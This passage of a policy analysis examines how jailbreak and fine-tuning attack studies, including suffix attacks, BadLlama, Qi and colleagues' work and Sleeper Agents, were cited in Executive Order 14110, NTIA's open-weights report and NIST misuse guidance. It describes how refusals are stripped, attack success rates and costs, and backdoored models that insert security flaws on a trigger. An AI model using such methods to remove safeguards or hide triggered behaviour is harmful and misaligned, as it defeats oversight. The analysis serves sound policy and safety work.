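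That leaves two papers. The suffix attack of Zou and colleagues had been public since July, and the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind it, had described it to non-technical readers in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. The newsletter called safety controls "almost useless" against the attack, a bold summary of a study in which the attack worked on about 2% of requests to Claude 2. The attack changes the prompt but not the model, so it fits the order's sentence on safeguards better than it fits the words "easily modified". The fine-tuning study by Qi and colleagues fits those words closely, but it appeared in early October. That is late for an order that fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, though a drafter can add a phrase at the last minute.

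The idea would have circulated without either paper. The weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked in March 2023. A team that included Peter Henderson, later a co-author of the Qi study, had already written *Self-Destructing Models*, on making models harder to adapt for harmful uses. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues brought the policy argument together in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, dated 9 October 2023. They argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

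Senators had heard a cruder version on 13 September, at a forum where Meta's chief executive gave opening remarks, published as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). According to press reports citing senators at the meeting, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that engineers had prompted Llama 2 to give detailed instructions for a biological weapon. A testy exchange with Zuckerberg followed. Harris's account was an anecdote, with no success rate or check of the model's answer, and the Senate did not write the order. Still, people in Washington were arguing about Llama 2's safeguards almost seven weeks before the order was signed.

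Accounts of the drafting name one outside contributor, the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged helping the White House with the draft. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported a larger role. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises the Politico story and connects RAND with the order's reporting requirements. Cruz was attacking the order, so his phrase "outsized role" may overstate RAND's part. He also points mainly to section 4, whereas the definition is in section 3. None of these accounts mentions an attack paper or says who wrote either phrase.

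DailyAI adds that RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also part-funded the GPT-4 study by Zhan and colleagues. A shared funder suggests that the people involved may have known one another's work, but it is poor evidence that a study shaped a text, and in this case the study came after the text.

Only the timing, therefore, suggests that the suffix attack and the Qi study influenced the order. A safer claim is that by autumn 2023 attack researchers and policy writers both thought a model's refusals could be removed, and that the order's drafters wrote as if they thought so too.

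### Red-teaming, reporting and a request for a report

The order described AI red-teaming as testing that often takes place in a controlled environment and together with the developer. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. It also required companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

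Until NIST's guidelines were ready, the reports had to include the results of any capability tests the company had run in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Companies also had to describe their mitigations. Although the definition treats safeguards as removable, the order did not specifically require companies to test how hard they are to remove, for example by measuring how often jailbreaks succeed or by fine-tuning a model and testing it again.

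The rules also missed the open models in the attack papers. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³

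which is less than a hundredth of the general threshold.

Section 4.6 of the order covered open models. It described published weights as a source of both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and gave the removal of safeguards as its example of a risk. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days. The first subject listed was the risk from people "fine-tuning" these models or "removing those models' safeguards". The White House had in effect accepted the central finding of the fine-tuning papers before anyone began the report, and wanted to know how much that finding mattered.

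### The cost of removing refusals, in note 33

The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet. The agency asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It then published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

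NTIA quoted the order's definition and then loosened it. The report uses "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, though it acknowledges that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities. In practice it classifies models by size alone, with a floor of 10 billion parameters, so the definition's "easily modified" wording no longer affects which models qualify. It calls Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, a dual-use foundation model, but elsewhere it says no current model helps people make weapons more than the internet does.

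*BadLlama* appears in the chapter on public safety, where note 33 puts the cost of removing the safety features of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 at less than $200, with performance retained. The note summarizes Gade and colleagues' findings fairly and names the model and its size, which policy documents often leave out. NTIA goes further in the sentence above the note, writing that open weights let malicious users exploit a model's existing capabilities and also "augment them to create more dangerous systems". The study supports only the part about existing capabilities, because it removed refusals and added no new ability.

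The price in note 33 was out of date when NTIA published it. In the same month, *Badllama 3* reported removing the safety fine-tuning from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in half an hour on a free cloud service, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30 minutes on a single processor. The note therefore overstated the cost and made open models look safer than they were. The smaller Llama 3 also falls below NTIA's size limit, although NTIA says it outperforms the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

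*BadLlama* appears again in note 37, with a confused account of what the attack removes. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter lists content filters, blocklists and prompt shields as a model's "built-in safeguards" and says that people with the weights can strip them. Filters and blocklists usually run outside the model, so someone who downloads the weights has no need to strip them. *BadLlama* removed refusal training, which NTIA's list omits. The conclusion is still right, since someone with the weights can get rid of both kinds of safeguard. The same note also cites a 2005 article comparing open-source with proprietary software, which long predates refusal training in chatbots.

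NTIA proposed that the government decide which models need testing before release. Lermen and colleagues had urged that such tests cover fine-tuning attacks, but NTIA did not ask for this.

### Closed models in notes 19, 39 and 41

NTIA acknowledges that closed models have the same weakness, and cites Zhan and colleagues for it twice. Note 19, in the *Background* chapter, cites them to support the statement that users can get around safeguards in closed models by jailbreaking the models or fine-tuning them through the provider's service. Zhan and colleagues did get around GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it, but they had early access that ordinary customers did not. The study of GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues would have better supported a claim about "users", because any paying customer could fine-tune that model.

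The next sentence in the chapter, which has no note, claims that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards of their own. Llama 2 does not fit that claim well, since the original 70-billion-parameter version refused nearly all the harmful requests that Lermen and colleagues tried. However, nothing in an open model prevents someone who has the weights from removing its refusals.

NTIA cites Zhan and colleagues again in note 39, for a passage meant to reassure. It writes that "more technical actors" can fine-tune closed models, but that countermeasures exist, such as moderating the data that customers send and adding safety examples during training. Zhan and colleagues needed little technical skill, since the interface only let them upload example conversations and choose the number of passes through them. The countermeasures did exist, but the cited paper reported that data moderation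 had failed, since the team's training examples still passed OpenAI's new filters.

The Qi study does not appear in the notes to either chapter. Note 36 does list a Stanford HAI article on whether models can be safe when adversaries can customise them, so NTIA encountered the subject through another source. In January 2024, a Stanford HAI brief had told policymakers about both adversarial and benign fine-tuning. NTIA's public-safety chapter discusses only the adversarial kind as a risk and treats ordinary customisation as a benefit. Its example is a company that fine-tunes a model into a therapy chatbot and adds filters suited to mental health. The company may end up with a safer product, but it may also have weakened the model's refusals without noticing, which was the brief's other finding.

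Note 41 is the least accurate of the notes on attacks. NTIA argues that attackers can practise on open models and apply what they learn to closed ones. Its example is that a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 also works on GPT-4 and Claude, for which it cites Seger and colleagues. Their paper is a policy analysis, and the example comes from the suffix attack experiment by Zou and colleagues.

The note differs from the original study in two ways. Zou and colleagues found the suffixes they tried on GPT-4 and Claude by searching on Vicuna and Guanaco, not Llama 2. The mix-up is understandable, because Vicuna is based on Meta's first Llama model. More importantly, the note uses "works on" for success rates, with the best single suffix, of about a third against GPT-4 and under 2% against Claude 2. By July 2024 Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the study could not have tested. An accurate note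 would have said that suffixes found on open models sometimes worked on the closed models of mid-2023, but rarely on one of them.

NTIA also cites the original paper by Zou and colleagues directly. In notes 72 and 73, under the benefits of open weights, it gives the paper as an example of safety research that depends on them. That is fair, because the search for suffixes needs a model's weights. NTIA therefore used the same experiment to support both the case for openness and the case against it, though it relied on an intermediary source when discussing the risk.

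### "Sleeper Agents" and note 18

The report's plainest statement on fine-tuning attacks is in its background chapter, where NTIA writes that adversaries can remove safeguards from open models by fine-tuning and then distribute the result, which limits the value of mitigations. The statement is true, and *BadLlama* would have supported it, but note 18 cites two other sources.

One is a March 2023 news story about the leak of Meta's first Llama model. It is good evidence that weights spread once they are out, but it isn't evidence about removing refusals, because that model had not been through the refusal training that Meta later gave the Llama 2 chatbots.

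The other is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

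This is nearly the reverse of NTIA's claim, which was that hostile training can undo a model's good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues studied bad behaviour that persists through safety training. A charitable reader could connect the paper to the end of NTIA's sentence, because someone who downloads a tampered model may be unable to repair it. But nobody in the study removed a safeguard from an open model, so a regulator who followed the note to learn how easily that happens would find no answer. The paper fits somewhat better in note 77, where NTIA cites it again for the point that malicious users could make capable AI harder to control.

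Note 79 is misplaced in a different way. It quotes a commenter, Anthony Barrett, who warned that people can remove safeguards "relatively easily" from open models, but NTIA attached the note to a sentence about how open weights help regulators and researchers monitor AI.

These slips do not change NTIA's main factual conclusion, which other studies support. But they make citation counts a misleading guide to what shaped the report, since a count would attribute to "Sleeper Agents" a finding it did not make and would leave out the Qi study.

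### Why NTIA accepted the attacks and rejected restrictions

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It based this recommendation on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, which NTIA cites in its notes, sets out how to assess marginal risk. An analyst first names a specific threat, estimates how much of it exists without open models, and looks at existing defences. The analyst then examines the evidence on what open models add, how easily defences could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

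Phishing illustrates the method. Suppose a model without refusals writes a perfect scam email every time, for an attack success rate of 100%. Criminals could already write such emails themselves or get them from a closed model, and mail filters catch many of them regardless of who wrote them. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how much the open model adds, which could be a lot if it makes scams cheaper, or could be little.

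The added risk is roughly the chance that someone removes the safeguards, multiplied by the extra harm that the stripped model then makes possible. *BadLlama* and its successors raise the estimate of that chance close to one, but the added risk is still close to zero if the extra harm is. NTIA could therefore accept nearly everything in the attack papers without finding in them a reason to restrict models.

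NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. Open models must pose more of the risk than comparable closed models. Large models must pose more of it than smaller models and other technology, such as search engines. Future releases must add to the risk from weights already in circulation, which nobody can recall. Note 30 quotes 17 comments in favour of this approach or a similar one. The commenters include Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and the US Chamber of Commerce, but also civil-society groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was more worried than most about misuse.

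NTIA declared that no current model gave more help with weapons than the internet did. The note to that sentence cites no supporting study and includes a counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold. The nearest support is a RAND experiment that NTIA cites in several neighbouring notes. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable biological attack plans were between teams with and without a language model. That was useful evidence about the models of 2023, but a single experiment cannot establish a claim about every model available when NTIA wrote. NTIA was more careful a few paragraphs later, where it warned that earlier evaluations might not cover all current models.

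Besides the marginal-risk argument, NTIA listed other arguments against restrictions: they could harm safety research, drive investment abroad, and be futile if the US acted alone while other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code. Together, these objections might have outweighed the risk even if it had been estimated to be larger.

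The framework has a weakness that NTIA partly admits. Evidence about a model's dangers usually comes from studying the model after its release, so a rule that requires proof of marginal risk may not take effect until it is too late to withhold the weights. Under the third condition, if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published, every release can also look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe open model is no excuse for publishing another, but it gave no method for adding up small increases in risk.

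The NTIA report proposed watching closed models as an early warning. If open models reach the same abilities some months later, the government has those months to prepare. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, another commenter estimated six months to a year, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

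In an appendix, NTIA offers a grid, as an illustration only, of how a decision might work. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If a master's degree and an unregulated specialist supplier were enough, the agency would consider restricting either the models or the materials. One option in the grid is security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through providers' services, the weakness that Zhan and colleagues had demonstrated. The report also cites their finding in a footnote.

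NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* keeps open the option of restricting some classes of model later, so officials could present the report in different ways. According to FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness", while Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, stressed more active monitoring. NTIA conceded that the government could not yet track many of the risks or respond to them effectively, so the monitoring it proposed instead of restrictions relied on a capacity that still had to be built.

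### The case for holding weights back

In its discussion of restrictions, NTIA quotes comments that propose measures milder than a ban. Barrett wanted staged release, in which a developer would first offer a model through a controlled service, wait long enough for serious harms to appear, and publish the weights only when confident that it could manage the risks. This addresses the timing problem because people can study the model while the developer can still withdraw it. However, it delays the release of the weights, and some attacks would not appear during the trial period because they require the weights.

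The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to prepare export controls for models with strong biological abilities, so that officials could act quickly if the need arose. It did not ask for controls on current models. It also pointed out that the small studies done so far had not tested models deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature. On this view, evidence of marginal risk was lacking partly because the relevant experiments had not been done.

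The centre's best example was Evo, an open model trained on genetic sequences. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. The centre argued that a developer's choice to leave an ability out "is far from final" once the weights are public, though it did not claim that the fine-tuned model was dangerous.

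This argument differs from *BadLlama*'s and bears more directly on NTIA's reasoning. Removing refusals exposes information a model already contains, so the attack achieves little if none of that information is dangerous. Training on specialist data can raise the second number in the product, the extra harm itself. It is also the more worrying sense of "easily modified to exhibit", which the fine-tuning attacks of 2023 did not test. NTIA quoted the Evo example in a note and agreed that fine-tuning on specialist data might increase the risk, but judged the size of the increase unclear.

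The decision against a general restriction was reasonable given the evidence available in July 2024, but the commenters had the stronger case on preparation. A government can replace monitoring with restrictions later, but it cannot recall published weights. If it chooses to wait, it therefore needs its tests and legal powers ready before evidence for restrictions emerges.

### Revocation and federal policy in late 2026

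Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A second order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to write a new action plan for AI. The revoked order's reporting duties lost their legal basis. NTIA's report had created no duties, so it contained nothing to repeal. The definition of a dual-use foundation model remained in NIST guidance.

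*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, went further towards openness than NTIA had. It left the decision to publish weights to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. NTIA had reached a similar position on restrictions, but it had done so by weighing marginal risks and had tied its position to monitoring. The plan supported open models mainly on the grounds of innovation and American leadership, so the attack findings played little part in its case.

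In 2026 the administration turned back to the most capable models. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the technology policy newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), quotes a new order's terms for "covered frontier models". Developers would work with the government to decide whether a model under development qualifies. They would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. The stated aims include stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

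For a developer that plans to publish weights, such access would come while a test could still change the decision. However, the quoted terms do not restrict publication or require anyone to fine-tune the model and test it again. Several bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law as of early December 2026.

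## NIST guidance on misuse and on attacks

NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance and cannot fine an AI company or block a model. Three of its texts deal with attacks on language models. NIST AI 800-1 advises developers on preventing deliberate misuse. NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, covers twelve kinds of risk, and attacks on models are a small part of it. NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. All three have reference lists, so readers can compare NIST's wording with the studies behind it.

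AI 800-1 matters most here because it turns attack findings into instructions. Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a new office within NIST, wrote AI 800-1 as part of the response. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a law firm summary, dates the first draft to 26 July 2024, the same day NIST issued the final AI 600-1. A second draft followed on 15 January 2025.

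### Two drafts of AI 800-1

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) set seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before training to reporting it after release. Under each objective, it listed practices, with recommendations for each. The institute kept that structure in the second draft (2025) but increased the number of endnotes from 50 to 111 and changed much of the advice on attacks.

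| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State of safeguards | Methods for testing them are immature | Methods are immature, and safeguards are often "brittle" |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Can weaken safeguards, and limits the options for preventing jailbreaks | Can weaken safeguards |
| Open weights | Consider when publication is appropriate | Consider offering the model through a controlled service first |
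| Red-teaming | Before concluding that attackers will fail, verify that a well-resourced red team fails | Evaluate whether a well-resourced red team can succeed |
| Risk too high to deploy | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Risk too high to develop | Change the plan, or do not develop the model | Change the plan, if necessary by delaying |

The institute became more open about attacks but asked somewhat less of developers. The July 2024 draft included the practice "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", which the later draft replaced with a recommendation for "appropriate deployment strategies". The practical difference may be small, since both drafts let each company decide how much risk to tolerate.

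The second draft is worse without the first draft's sentence on jailbreaks. In Practice 5.1 of the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to work out whether each planned release would let an attacker use the model through an interface, fine-tune it through an interface, or obtain its weights. It warned that fine-tuning "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking" and that publishing the weights limits a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The second draft asks only whether a release would change how many people have access and how much access they have.

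The first draft's table of safeguards had a separate row for open weights, with a note that a developer's outer safeguards, such as user checks and misuse detection, become less effective once an attacker has the weights. The second draft omitted both and instead advised developers to consider releasing a model in stages and to bear in mind that they can hardly undo publication. For models already published, the U.S. AI Safety Institute added advice to keep a channel for reports of misuse and to work with the websites that host models against versions "intended to increase misuse". Neither draft deals more directly than this with altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests.

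### What the public comments changed

NIST announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which credits comments from more than 70 experts. The announcement lists changes on marginal risk, open models and the roles of companies other than the original developer, but does not attribute any change to a particular commenter. Evidence of a commenter's influence therefore has to come from comparing the commenter's requests with NIST's edits.

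The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, had asked for all three of those changes. It argued that the first draft put an unfair burden on open models, because nobody can withdraw access to downloaded weights or monitor how people use them. It later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and two edits support this claim. The Alliance wanted developers of open models to set up "output feedback mechanisms", and the second draft has a "feedback mechanism" for published weights. The Alliance also argued that an objective on model theft makes little sense for a model that its owner gives away. NIST renamed that objective and added "(if necessary)" to the title, although the first draft had already limited it to cases where secrecy is needed.

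The Alliance's claim is weaker on marginal risk. In the first draft, NIST had already told developers to compare a model with the tools criminals have anyway, and NTIA had just built its report on open weights around the same idea. Other groups also saw their requests in the result. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, welcomed the inclusion of several of its themes, above all the advice for companies further down the supply chain. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed more detail on timing across a model's life cycle. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked NIST, in its comment on the first draft, to reorganise the whole document around that life cycle, but NIST kept its seven objectives and added a diagram.

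One edit is easier to trace. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment with the same title as the guidance, Schuett, Williams and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford proposed new wording for particular practices. They suggested adding physical security to the plans in Practice 2.2, and the second draft mentions it in exactly that place. But they took the idea from a G7 code of conduct, which any other commenter could have read.

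Schuett and colleagues had less success with their proposals on attacks. They wanted developers to consider, before each release, whether to restrict how other companies may adjust the model. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. NIST adopted neither proposal. The comment twice cited three studies of GPT-4 and Llama 2, by Zhan, Lermen, Gade and their colleagues, as evidence that people can remove safeguards, but none of them is in the second draft's endnotes. NIST may have chosen not to use the references, or they may not have reached the person who kept the notes.

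Neither the Alliance nor Schuett and colleagues asked for the new sentence on brittle safeguards. The Alliance had complained that NIST listed unsolved problems in one section and then gave advice as if they had been solved. That complaint may have encouraged plainer language, but it did not mention jailbreaks, and the sentence may equally have come from the institute's staff.

### The evidence for "underdeveloped and brittle"

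In section 4 of the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle". It gives the example of models trained to decline harmful requests, which will often comply if an adversary reframes the request or adds text to the prompt. Endnote 16 cites the suffix attack paper by Zou and colleagues and *Sandwich Attack* (2024) by Bibek Upadhayay and Vahid Behzadan.

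The suffix attack exactly matches NIST's wording about added text. "Often" is also fair for four of the five closed models in that study, where the same suffix worked on between 29% and 47% of requests, but it is wrong for Claude 2, where that suffix worked on less than 2%. NIST's sentence covers foundation models in general, so it omits this exception, as NTIA's report did. It also omits that finding a suffix requires the weights of some model, though not those of the model under attack.

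*Sandwich Attack* fills part of that gap. Upadhayay and Behzadan needed only ordinary access to a chatbot. Their prompts mix several languages because safety training tends to be less thorough in languages with less training text. They reported harmful answers from models by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of these models, Claude 3 Opus, was newer than any in the suffix study and was still in use when NIST published the draft.

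Attacks that rely on language need careful scoring, however. Nguyen and colleagues found that a different attack, which translates requests, seemed to succeed nearly every time under a crude scoring method but hardly ever under a strict one. Their finding does not refute *Sandwich Attack*, which used another method on more capable models, but it gives regulators a reason to ask how the researchers judged the answers before relying on the result.

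Neither paper is mainly about reframing, the other half of NIST's example. Zou and colleagues reworded some requests by hand, but only in a small side test. A study of hand-written jailbreaks would have been a better source, and several existed. NIST's sentence still described the models available in January 2025 reasonably well. It is too uniform for late 2026, because the best-defended closed models now take experts much longer to break, while anyone with the weights can still cheaply remove an open model's safeguards.

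### Fine-tuning by people who mean no harm

Both drafts cover fine-tuning through a provider's service in almost the same words, in a table of possible mitigations in Appendix B. Both drafts say developers should consider when to allow it, since users could teach the model about dangerous tasks or "reduce how often the model refuses" harmful requests. The endnote cites Qi and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

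The part about refusals matches the study, but the part about dangerous data goes beyond it. The study's examples taught the model to comply, and nobody measured whether it had learned anything dangerous. NIST also gives no figures for cost or success, so a developer reading the table can't tell how much time or equipment the attack requires.

More importantly, NIST leaves out Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless training data also weakens refusals. The paper's full title, which ends "Even When Users Do Not Intend To!", is in the endnote, but the table describes only what a user might do on purpose.

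AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse and expressly excludes accidental harm. Misuse made possible by accidentally weakened refusals still falls within its scope, because the person who fine-tunes a model need not be the person who misuses it. Suppose a bank trains a model on its customer-service records and unknowingly weakens the model's refusals. If a fraudster then gets the bank's chatbot to write scam messages, that is deliberate misuse, even though the bank meant no harm.

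The omission affects the advice. A provider can guard against malicious customers by screening them and their data, but if harmless training also weakens refusals, someone has to test every altered model again. The second draft has a section for companies that adapt other people's models, in which the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells them that their design decisions can affect misuse risk. But it points them to the objectives on mitigation and monitoring, while the instructions for testing safeguards are under the objective on measurement. A diligent company would probably find those instructions, since the mitigation objective refers back to red-teaming, but a busy one might not. The glossary doesn't help either, because it describes fine-tuning as something people often use to "mildly modify a model's behavior".

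### Mitigations with thin evidence

Appendix B also recommends training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards. Both drafts cite *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) by Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell and colleagues.

Henderson and colleagues wanted to publish a model that people could adapt for good uses but not for a chosen bad one. During training, their method repeatedly plays the part of an attacker who fine-tunes the model for the bad use. It then adjusts the model's original weights so that the attacker's training works badly. In simplified form, it looks for weights *θ* that make this quantity small:

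*L*good(*θ*) − *λ* · *L*bad(*θ*ₖ)

*L*good is the model's error on the permitted task, and *L*bad is its error on the forbidden task after the imagined attacker has trained it for *k* steps, which turns *θ* into *θ*ₖ. A good solution has a low *L*good and a high *L*bad, and *λ* sets how much the second aim counts relative to the first.

The team tested this on a small BERT-type model, which sorts text into categories and does not hold conversations. The permitted task was identifying a person's profession from a short biography, and the forbidden task was identifying their gender. The method largely prevented the forbidden task without harming performance on the permitted one.

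That was a promising first experiment, but it is poor support for NIST's sentence. The model had no refusals, so the experiment could not show that refusals survive fine-tuning. It showed that a model far smaller than the dual-use models AI 800-1 covers can resist learning one narrow skill. The defence is also designed for an attacker who trains roughly as the developer imagined, but a real attacker can train for longer or with other settings.

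By January 2025, NIST had better but less encouraging evidence available. Tamirisa and colleagues had applied a related idea to modern language models, and Qi, Wei and colleagues had then defeated their method. An accurate entry would have called such training a research direction that had not yet withstood determined attacks. NIST does warn above the table that mitigations vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should rely on them only with evidence. This warning keeps the entry from being reckless, but readers cannot tell from it which entries are weak.

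The entry on unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, has a similar fault. NIST cites *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which is mainly a warning against trusting the technique. They examined a model that others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books and found that it still answered questions on them about as well as the original model. NIST's list of unlearning methods also includes "zero-shot learning", the ability to handle categories that a model never saw in training, which has nothing to do with forgetting.

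Appendix D of the second draft, on chemical and biological weapons, is more careful. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends filtering dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse, and then lists the limits. A model may work out some of the missing biology from related material, and the filter may hinder legitimate researchers. An attacker who steals the weights can also train the model on the excluded data. This last point is correct but too narrow, since anyone can do the same with weights that a developer has published.

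### Red-teaming at each level of access

The attack studies have the most practical effect in Practice 4.2, where NIST asks developers to attack their own safeguards before release, much as the researchers did, and to record what the attack required.

The developer first gives a red team a specific goal. If the real task would be dangerous, such as building a weapon, the goal can be a safe substitute that is at least as easy. If the team fails at the substitute, that is evidence that an attacker would fail at the real task.

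Next, the developer compares the team's skill, time and money with those of a likely attacker. Where the team has less, the developer should make up for it, for instance by giving the team more access or splitting the task into parts. NIST cites *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that testers who can only send questions to a model will miss faults.

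The gap in resources matters because a small test can miss an attack that would nearly always work for someone patient enough to keep trying. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, a red team that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing all of them fail, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. An attacker who also makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The developer then considers every level of access an attacker might have, from using the model through an interface to possessing its code and weights, and finds the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. For example, a team might fail with chat access but succeed within two days once it can fine-tune the model. The developer could then sell chat access and withhold fine-tuning, or add checks to the fine-tuning service and test again. If the team succeeds only with the weights, a hosted service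 may be safe enough even though publishing the weights is not. This approach accurately reflects the research, which had found that a model that is hard to attack from outside can be easy to attack with the weights.

But the U.S. AI Safety Institute names only the two ends of the range. Fine-tuning through a service lies between them, and the institute cut the sentence from Practice 5.1 that listed it as a separate level. A developer could follow Practice 4.2 in good faith and never test the attack that Qi and colleagues carried out.

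Another new recommendation is to test the model without its safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. The comparison shows how much difference the safeguards make. Their weakness hardly matters if the model cannot do the dangerous task even without them. But if the safeguards are all that stops the model from doing it, the developer's whole case for release depends on nobody finding a way around them. None of the main attack studies of 2023 made that comparison for weapons, because they counted compliant answers and did not test whether the answers worked.

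The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidance was less rigorous than the first in some respects. In July 2024, the institute told developers to rely on outside experts independent of the company. The January 2025 draft made independence one of several factors in choosing a team, and the Center for Democracy & Technology asked NIST to encourage developers to include independent experts. The first draft also recommended documenting results at varying levels of access. The second recommends recording what access the team had and giving a high-level summary of the outcome, which could hide the fact that a model is safe when used through an interface but unsafe when someone has its weights.

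### A margin for attacks nobody has found yet

A red team can only try the attacks it knows or invents in the time available. Both drafts therefore suggest a margin of safety, because people will keep learning how to improve a model and get around its safeguards after release. NIST cites *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey of jailbreak methods, for the point about safeguards. A survey suits this claim, which is about the steady arrival of new attacks rather than the success of any one of them.

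The two drafts define the margin differently. In the first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute placed it between the estimated risk and the most risk that the company would tolerate. If *R* is the estimate, *m* the margin and *T* the tolerance, a company may release the model only if

*R* + *m* ≤ *T*

For example, a company that sets its risk tolerance at 10 on some scale and wants a margin of 4 should not release a model with an estimated risk of 7.

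The second draft defines the margin as the gap between the estimated risk and the real-world risk, but the term probably refers to an allowance for error that the developer adds to its estimate before comparing the total with its tolerance. The literal definition makes little sense, because a developer cannot choose how wrong its estimate will be. Under the likely meaning, the rule is the same as before, but the first wording was clearer, and a company could have checked its decision against it.

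NIST asks for a larger margin when the harm would be worse or the estimate less certain, but does not otherwise say how large it should be. The attack research suggests that models with published weights also need a larger margin than hosted ones. The provider of a hosted model can repair it when someone publishes a new jailbreak, so the margin has to last only until the repair. Because published weights cannot be repaired, their margin has to cover every attack that anyone will ever find. In Practice 4.2, NIST comes close to this point by asking whether the developer could fix a newly disclosed flaw quickly, but it never applies the question to open models.

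To guard against stale results, the first draft also told developers to state how long a red-team result should hold and to assume that attackers would learn any trick made public during that time. The second draft keeps the point about public information but drops the stated period. Dropping it was a mistake, because without an end date a company is more likely to keep citing a test result long after attackers have found new methods.

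### The Generative AI Profile

AI 600-1 is much broader in scope. It lists twelve risks of generative AI, from false statements to energy use, and suggests about 200 actions to manage them. Attacks on models come up mainly under information security, where NIST describes prompt injection and data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from. NIST distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the malicious prompt, from indirect injection, or agent hijacking. Its discussion of hijacking draws on work by Kai Greshake and colleagues, who demonstrated such attacks on real applications in 2023.

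The Profile covers jailbreaks in its discussion of dangerous and violent content. NIST explains that many systems limit how they answer certain prompts but may still respond harmfully to prompts that are new or less explicit. This is a fair explanation of why refusal training fails, and more informative than just saying that people can bypass safeguards. However, the Profile does not indicate how often the attacks work, on which models, or what resources they require.

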